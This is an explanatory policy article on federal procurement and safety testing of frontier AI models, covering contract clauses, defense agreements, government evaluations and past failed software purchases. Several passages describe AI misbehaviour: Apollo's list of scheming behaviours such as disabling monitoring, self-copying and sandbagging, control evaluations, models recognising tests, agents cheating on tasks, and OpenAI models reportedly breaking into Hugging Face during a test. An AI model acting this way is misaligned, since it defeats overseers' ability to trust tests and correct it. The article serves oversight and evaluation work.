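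Staff at agencies with older contracts can still type test questions like any other user, and the standard commercial clause already reserves a right to "inspect or test" what the vendor supplies. But these agencies may lack automated access to the live system, a period when both the old and new models are available, and a warning when the safeguards get weaker. Grok, which received an adverse report from GSA's own staff, may therefore be among the models that agencies have the least contractual help to test.

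### What the critics wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. ACT (2026), a trade group for small developers, was more positive and thanked GSA for narrowing the rule's scope after March.

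GSA no longer requires contractors to extend the foreign-control rules to fully open-source models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Models with only their weights published are not exempt. The change matters little for testing, because an agency can download either kind and test it on its own computers without anyone's permission.

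An earlier change probably helped safety more. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, GSA pulled back a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" that had been in its March draft. Under that licence, a vendor's system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies, although the vendor did not have to retrain the model. This ban could arguably have covered a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, so a government tester who found that the model refused every disguised request might have found a breach of contract.

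In June GSA also made it easier for vendors to withhold information by exempting trade secrets from the documents they must supply on request. Vendors must still disclose how they test for the "unbiased AI principles" if an agency asks, even though GSA has removed the list of principles from the clause. An agency could use these documents to check how a vendor measured political bias, but they may contain nothing about how well the model resists misuse.

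Most of the public argument was about politics. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, was delighted that GSA had cut the principles, and told Will that the change reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause would do much less harm, but worried that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

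Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her concern is stronger because the government does not have to publish its tests or results. An agency could suspend a model after a secret test of its politics, and neither the vendor nor the public could tell whether the test was fair. Publishing the scores and a few sample questions would largely address her concern, and the agency could keep the other questions secret.

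## Defense agreements and military testing

The Defense Department can buy AI outside the Schedule and without GSA's language model clause or most of the ordinary purchasing rules. It also has an older and more demanding system for testing new equipment than civilian agencies do, but it does not usually have to use that system when it buys a commercial chatbot.

### How an other transaction agreement works

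An other transaction agreement is not legally a procurement contract, so the FAR does not apply to it. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, call such agreements "a blank page for wide-open negotiation". They wrote the paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

The rules that do not apply to these agreements include the FAR's detailed competition procedures, cost accounting standards and standard clauses. The department can still negotiate the usual right to inspect or test into an agreement, but only if an official thinks to ask for it and the company accepts.

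Under a prototype agreement, the company builds a trial version, and an official decides whether it has met the agreement's "success metrics", some of which can be subjective. If it has, the department can award a production agreement. The department doesn't need to hold a new competition for this if it held one for the prototype.

A safety test could fit better here than anywhere in the Schedule rules. For example, the department could refuse to buy the full version if testers got nerve agent instructions out of the prototype more than once in 1,000 attempts.

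### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). HigherGov, a contracts database, lists OpenAI's as a prototype other transaction agreement that began in June 2025 and now runs to June 2027. The listed potential value is just under $2 million, which suggests that the department had committed only about 1% of the ceiling.

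DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the department would not say whether it had vetted the models before the awards. A defense official said only that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does "rigorous safety testing" but gave no details of any testing for the department.

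Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was happy for staff to experiment, but said the government needed to see the companies' test results and be able to run its own tests before operational use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said proper testing usually takes much longer than the department took to make these awards. She accepted that some experimental projects might not need such testing.

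The department could reasonably argue that a prototype is itself a kind of test, but only if staff keep it away from real decisions. Shanahan suspected that people in the Pentagon were already using such models against the rules.

The agreements include some work on risk. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. According to an extract on the AI Now Institute's page of the same title, the companies had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting dangers from their own future models. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest. Developers probably know best what their next models will be able to do, so their forecasts are useful, but a forecast cannot replace a test of the model the department has bought.

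The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a version of OpenAI's agreement that lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver. That version defines mission models as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI said this was draft wording that it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The department later said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, which allows use on classified networks, still has the heading about testing, but the department has redacted the text under it.

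OpenAI's agreement provides for testing, but outsiders do not know what counts as a pass. This matters because a tester could count a safe refusal as a fault under the disputed phrase, as under the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft.

### Whether the military's own tests cover a chatbot

The military tests new systems in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults under controlled conditions and try to find their causes. In operational testing, people similar to the eventual users try the system in realistic conditions. Before either stage, officials write a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which sets out what the testers will measure and what results the system must achieve.

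Suppose an Army supply office wants a chatbot to plan fuel deliveries. In developmental testing, engineers could feed it false road reports to see whether it detected the contradictions, or hide instructions in a document to see whether it followed them. In operational testing, supply staff could use it during an exercise, with poor connections and little time. Developmental testing could include a model-level evaluation, while operational testing is closer to a use-case evaluation.

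Congress requires major weapon systems to undergo operational testing before full production. Neither a chatbot for office staff nor a prototype with a $200 million ceiling is a major weapon system. If the department built the same model into a major weapon, the weapon would need operational testing with the model inside it.

Pistillo and Stix quote the department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI, under which a system should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behaviour. But they describe practical directions for testing this as "long-awaited". Both stages therefore seem largely optional for a stand-alone commercial chatbot. OMB's testing rules do not make up for this on classified networks, because they exempt national security systems.

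The department also has fewer people to oversee testing. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself" as a sign that the department wanted faster adoption without the usual rigour. The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, so it probably would not have tested ChatGPT, but the department lost people who could have helped others design such a test.

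### The 30-day target

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, published Hegseth's AI strategy. In it, he directed the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release" and said this would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

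Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most of the rules that might require military testing of a chatbot are department policy, so the board could presumably waive them.

The strategy does call for one kind of model test. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would be another primary criterion. He did not ask for benchmarks on resistance to misuse or on whether operators can shut a model down.

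Thirty days is very short for the department's two stages of testing. Pistillo and Stix's sample wording for a test plan leaves the numbers blank but measures human red-teaming in thousands of hours. Six testers working 40 hours a week would need about 29 days to complete even 1,000 hours, leaving about a day for operational testing, fixing any faults and writing up the results.

The department could make the target more realistic by hiring more testers, automating much of the work, or reusing results from an earlier model where the new one has not changed much. It could also ask for access before release, as the administration did with GPT-5.6. Without early access, the deadline favours tests that engineers have already written and can run overnight, which are the least likely to find a new kind of fault.

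Even so, a month's wait would have been useful with GPT-5.6, which civilian agencies got the day after its release on 9 July. A military office that used the full 30 days would have known about the attack on Hugging Face by the time they ended on 8 August.

In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agencies must also ensure that systems in use are "robust, steerable, controllable", and that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on.

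The approval rule could give military officials a chance to see test results before an update, a chance civilian agencies do not get under FedRAMP's notification rules. But an official who also has to meet the 30-day target has a strong reason to approve the update quickly.

### Apollo's proposal to use the existing stages

In October 2025, three months before Hegseth's strategy, Pistillo and Stix proposed adding tests to the stages the military already has. The tests would be based on two principles in the department's AI policy, reliability and governability. A model is reliable if it does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behaviour. It is governable if people can disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves.

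Their main concern is scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. They list eight behaviours that testers should look for in a model: disabling its monitoring, copying itself to another computer, deliberately doing badly on a test, sabotaging a task, secretly reporting its users to outsiders, cheating on a measured goal, using tools without permission, and lying.

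They also propose control evaluations to find out what would happen if a scheming model got past the first set of tests. Human testers play the part of the model and try to defeat the safeguards around it, such as monitoring software or a rule that a person must approve important actions.

Under this plan, the Army supply office would first set an acceptable rate for each kind of failure in its test plan. Engineers would then run the tests in a closed environment. If the chatbot passed, staff would try it on unclassified, low-stakes work such as routine documents. A weaker AI model that the testers trusted could check the chatbot's output for suspicious behavior. If it flagged something, the engineers could rerun that conversation thousands of times in the laboratory to see what the chatbot might have done next. The chatbot would not plan real deliveries until later.

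For models that the department was already buying, Pistillo and Stix wanted to put the acceptable failure rates into the success metrics of prototype agreements. A company whose model failed would not get a production agreement. This is sensible because it needs no new law or rulemaking and gives the company a financial reason to cooperate. They also point out that the public may never get access to models customised for the military, so outside researchers could not find faults that the department missed.

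The department has since shown how it could get around a condition that requires testing only before a production agreement. It allowed OpenAI's models to be used on classified networks by updating the company's prototype agreement, so the test would have come too late to affect that deployment. The condition would work better if it applied to any use on real work, whatever the department called the agreement.

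Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can show a model is reliable, so their tests can only look for warning signs. They acknowledge that researchers cannot yet say exactly how much scheming is too much, so the acceptable rates would mainly rule out clearly bad models. They also note that some models recognise tests and may behave better during them, and that a control evaluation is convincing only if the human testers are at least as good at evading safeguards as the model is.

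The proposal is also narrow. An honest, obedient chatbot could pass every test for scheming and still get the fuel calculations wrong or help an insider with something dangerous, so the supply office would also need accuracy and misuse tests. Apollo tests models for scheming, so it would benefit from more government demand for such tests, although that does not make the reasoning wrong.

### The Anthropic dispute

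The best-known argument over a defense AI agreement was about permitted uses. It began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses".

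| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI signs its agreement for classified networks |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a supply chain risk |
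| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| Late August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the department |

Much of this chronology comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An earlier ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, describes the disagreement neutrally. Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use its technology for the two prohibited purposes. The department said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Both sides accepted that the department could stop using Claude and find another vendor.

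The parties argued in court over whether the government could go further. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin called the record justifying these actions "slim". She ruled that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

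The two courts reached different results partly because the department had used two separate legal powers. The appeals court reviewed the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and upheld it two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems posed a national security risk. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

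By 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic extended its OneGov offer to the end of October, so civilian agencies seem to have regained access to Claude by the autumn.

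### Permitted uses and test results

A contract can permit or ban the department's use of a model for a task without establishing how well the model performs it. If the department wanted a model to choose targets, testers could measure how often it mistook an ambulance for an army truck.

The two sides could have made permission depend on test results. For example, a contract could allow a model to help select targets only after its error rate in operational testing fell below an agreed figure, and require a new test after each update. This might have narrowed the disagreement about autonomous weapons, which is partly about reliability. They would still have had to agree on the figure and on who would run the test.

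Testing would have done little to resolve the disagreement about surveillance. Someone who opposes mass surveillance will not object less because a model identifies people accurately, so a restriction on use is the right tool. OpenAI took that approach. According to the terms it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department understands the contract to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. The Intercept argues that the agreement still allows any use the government considers legal.

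In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for work on its classified networks. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists SpaceX, which now runs xAI, among them. Two months earlier, Senator Warren had asked the Pentagon whether it had done its own testing of Grok. The Pentagon may have tested Grok privately, but an "all lawful uses" term would not have required it to.

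## Government model tests and whether buyers see them

Several parts of the federal government test frontier models or have announced plans to. Agencies that buy the models rarely see the results, and no published document gives any of the testers the power to stop a purchase when a model does badly.

| Source of evidence | What testers examine | When | Who sees the results | Power over purchases |
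|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Major new models | Before and after release | CAISI and, presumably, the developer | None |
| USAi, GSA's trial platform | Models that GSA may offer on the platform | Before GSA adds them | GSA, plus any agency that runs its own trial | GSA can keep a model off USAi, but agencies can buy it elsewhere |
| The GSA and CAISI partnership | How models perform in federal work | Before agencies deploy them | GSA has not said | None announced |
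| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before a limited release | Security agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None, though the government has held back releases |

### CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so some reports now call it CAISSI.

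CAISI gets models early because developers agree to share them. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

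Early access lets CAISI find faults that a developer can fix before customers have the model. But CAISI depends on developers' goodwill to get the models, so it has a reason not to embarrass them with bad scores. An official comparing Claude with Grok can't assume that CAISI has tested both, or that it would share the scores if it had.

CAISI can publish useful comparisons of models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that the Chinese company's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A similar comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help federal buyers much more, since few agencies are likely to buy DeepSeek.

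CAISI has also started to help build tests for other parts of government. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that develops AI evaluations, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from a research partnership with CAISI announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its 600 questions cover chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous applications. For example, a question might be about a process that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one.

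Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically got around half right, and the best scored roughly 67%. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

This is a model-level evaluation, but a buyer could not assume that a higher accuracy score is better. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly is a better chemistry assistant than one that answers 50% correctly, but the same ability could make it more helpful to someone making a weapon. The buyer would also need to know how often each model refused the questions that experts considered most dangerous.

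Scale keeps the questions private, so an agency can't simply download DualChem and run it. DualChem also took about 20 months to produce and covers only one field, although Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the company could easily repeat the work in others.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give CAISI's findings more influence over when companies release models, but it would not obviously make contracting officers more likely to see them.

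### USAi

GSA's USAi platform lets agencies experiment with various models. The benefits office could give several models the same 50 old letters and count how often each model left out an appeal deadline. This would be a good, cheap use-case evaluation, and the office would see the results immediately. Staff could also enter disguised requests for dangerous help, but few benefits offices would know how to write them or judge the answers.

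GSA's safety team does some of the harder testing itself, but GSA has shared little about it. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond to questions about current practice, the scoring and any plans to publish assessments.

A bad or unfinished test can keep a model off USAi without affecting the rest of the market, as happened with Grok. A model could also be missing for an innocent reason, such as an unfinished contract, so an official who noticed its absence could wrongly take it as a warning.

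A trial on USAi also does not exactly reproduce the product an agency will buy, because the vendor's version may have different settings or extra tools. The trial should still be a fair guide to how well a model summarises letters, but less so to how well the product resists misuse.

### The GSA and NIST partnership

In March 2026, GSA and NIST announced that CAISI would support USAi by helping GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and carry out "hands-on testing within real federal workflows". The two agencies also promised evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use.

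The plan makes sense because CAISI has the kind of experts many agencies lack. With one well-written checklist, dozens of agencies could avoid writing their own.

However, GSA and CAISI do not appear to have published the guidelines or checklists as of early December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. DualChem came from CAISI's separate agreement with Scale. GSA may be using CAISI's methods internally, but other agencies can't benefit from work they haven't seen. Those agencies have needed this work more since October, when GSA's language model clause began giving them a right to run their own tests.

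The announcement also did not set a pass mark or give either agency power to block a purchase. GSA said the aim was to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Good tests could serve all three goals, but the goals would conflict if a model failed a test, and GSA did not explain what would happen then.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House has meanwhile set up its own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".

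The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A developer that chooses to take part can then:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
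3. work with the government to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave clear instructions for making a nerve agent could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

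A model is "covered" because it is good at hacking, not because it failed a test. The same skill makes it good at finding weaknesses that defenders need to fix, and in the same order Trump told the government's cybersecurity agency to help other agencies get covered models where appropriate. A contracting officer who learned that a model was covered might therefore reasonably treat that as a reason to avoid it or to buy it.

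The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake, and proposes adding independent assessors. The NSA has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a hacking test could teach attackers something and let developers train their models to pass it. But it could probably describe its method and error rates in general terms without revealing the questions.

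### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day.

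The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

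The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, citing reasons that included national security and commercial confidentiality.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index of these records lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so the government seems to have been choosing who got early access before it had settled the rules.

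Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November, and the framework apparently remains secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

The administration has shown that it can act on what it learns about a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. That is a fair description of those weeks. OpenAI formally agreed to the request, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose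 its market would find it hard to refuse.

A worrying test result could stop a purchase indirectly, because an agency can't buy a model that its developer isn't allowed to release. But once the government allows a release, the order adds no further check for federal customers, who received GPT-5.6 a day after the public did.

### Whether a contracting officer can use the results

The order does not mention contracting officers or require anyone to send them test results. An officer at the benefits office would probably lack the clearance to read a classified score. Even an officer with clearance could hardly cite the score in an unclassified explanation of why the agency chose Gemini over ChatGPT, and the losing vendor could not challenge it.

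The officer could ask the vendor instead. The government may share its assessments with developers, so OpenAI might know how its model did. But OpenAI may not be allowed to share a classified assessment, and a reseller might know nothing about it. The officer could also read the developer's system card, which OMB already tells agencies to request. System cards sometimes mention government testing, but a statement that CAISI tested a model is much less informative than the score.

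Agencies could start asking bidders whether they took part in the review. TechTarget notes that it is unclear whether the review will really be voluntary for companies bidding for government contracts. If agencies favoured developers that had shared their models, companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate, but the agencies still wouldn't know whether the models had passed.

The government's decision to allow a release also does not prove that a model is safe. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, but it is unclear whether its reviewers knew of the attack on Hugging Face or would have considered it a reason to object.

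### How much the models differ

Better information would matter because the main models behave differently. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One part tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, in 25 scenarios. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated on its work.

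| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In a benefits office, cheating might mean that an agent told to clear a backlog marks claims as reviewed without reading them. Managers would see the backlog disappear and might not notice the problem until people appealed. An agent that does this in half of its tasks is a very different product from one that does it in fewer than one in a hundred.

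The two Google models differ more than Gemini 4 Neon and Grok do. This is awkward for GSA, which listed "Gemini" as a brand and has spoken of approving models by family. An official who read that Google's newest model rarely cheats and ordered a cheaper one with the same family name could get a model that cheats nearly eight times as much.

Small differences in the results deserve less weight. If Gray Swan ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude, while the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok would take at least 11.

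Cheating is also only one kind of bad behaviour, and a model that never cheats might still help someone make a weapon. The versions that agencies use may have different settings and tools than the ones tested. Gray Swan works in AI security and benefits from interest in the subject, so a second tester should try to repeat the results. Even so, the tracker is more useful to a buyer than a classified test because any contracting officer can read it.

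A buyer can't solve every problem by choosing the model with the best score, though. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that it had bypassed the misuse safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but all four developers replied that their products had since improved.

### What a test before deployment cannot settle

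Even if CAISI tested every model and sent the scores to every contracting officer, the officers would still have to decide how far to trust a score once the product was in use.

A test score applies only to the version tested. If an agency tested GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the result would not show whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was promoting by September, was safer. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without replacing it by editing its system prompt, as apparently happened with Grok.

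Adding tools causes a similar problem, because a chatbot connected to staff email and the claims database can do harm that a text-only version can't. Testers can't easily try every combination of tools in advance. Five tools that can each be switched on or off make 32 combinations, and the vendor may add more tools later.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time. People scored about 92%, and guessing would score 50%. Those models are well over a year old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

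Models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware that they were being tested. The more aware the models were, the fewer covert actions they took, such as secretly breaking a rule. A model that rarely misbehaves in a laboratory may therefore misbehave more often in an office.

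A model can also cheat on the test, as OpenAI's models apparently did by breaking into Hugging Face. If nobody had noticed, the testers would have recorded a very high score.

These problems mostly make a good result less reassuring. A bad result is still informative, because a model that helps with a weapon even when it detects signs of a test is unlikely to be safer in ordinary use. An agency can therefore reject a model based on a test with more confidence than it can accept one.

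Agencies can also make their tests harder to recognise. Each month, the benefits office could mix a few old letters with known answers into an ordinary day's work, using the same account and tools as its staff. It would soon notice if an update made the summaries worse, but would be much less likely to notice if the model had become more willing to help with a nerve agent, because a request for chemistry help among claimants' letters would look much like a test.

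## Past government software purchases that failed on testing

Governments had trouble testing software long before they bought frontier models. Auditors, courts and reporters have examined four purchases in detail: a Microsoft cloud service, the HealthCare.gov website, a health record system for veterans, and a system for detecting unemployment fraud in Michigan. In the three federal cases, officials avoided part of the full purchasing or review process. Michigan held an ordinary competition, so its case helps test whether speed was to blame.

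### Microsoft GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorised it on 26 December 2024, although its own reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

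Microsoft's cloud service GCC High entered government before FedRAMP had reviewed it. FedRAMP had a backlog, so agencies could check a cloud service against FedRAMP's standards themselves, start using it, and leave FedRAMP to review it later. Microsoft hired an outside firm to assess GCC High, and the Justice Department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 the department's deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's review began that April.

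Providers must encrypt data as it moves between servers because hackers can intercept it. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how each service did this. When Microsoft said that was too difficult, the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

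John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called FedRAMP's requests for diagrams a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for drawing them. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it expected, which weakens his complaint. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start over. Chinese hackers had recently broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised, and Conrad understood that the White House would back him if he stood firm. At a meeting that December, Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Without FedRAMP's approval, she would have been the official responsible if the product were hacked, and her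 department could not easily stop using it. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions about GCC High.

Pete Waterman restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC-H after becoming FedRAMP's director in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of its many services, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team still favoured approval, because refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP approved GCC-H with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

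The Justice Department could have prevented this by waiting for FedRAMP's decision before deploying the product. FedRAMP could have refused authorisation at any point, but a refusal would have been more disruptive as the product spread. By late 2024 other agencies were using it, and Microsoft had sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing.

The known harm is that for nearly five years agencies kept sensitive data in GCC High, a system whose risks they could not measure. Nobody has quantified that harm, and ProPublica did not link any breach to GCC High itself. One risk has since become public. The Justice Department bars non-citizens from maintaining its systems unless it grants a waiver, but it learned from ProPublica that Microsoft had used engineers in China. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but acknowledges that its written security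 plan did not mention them. It has stopped using engineers in China for government systems.

Microsoft stands by its products. It says it has met FedRAMP's conditions and that FedRAMP never shared the reviewers' damning conclusion with it. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had made "significant reforms" since 2020 and that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. The approval was poor even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was that they did not have enough information.

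FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it authorises products at a record pace. Former staff told ProPublica it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Automated evidence may let a small team review more services, but it would not have settled the argument over GCC High, which required experts who could recognise an incomplete answer.

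### Assessors paid by the vendor

The companies that assess cloud services for FedRAMP are supposed to be independent, but the vendors they assess choose and pay them. An assessor who writes a harsh report may lose a client. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they would not put in their official reports.

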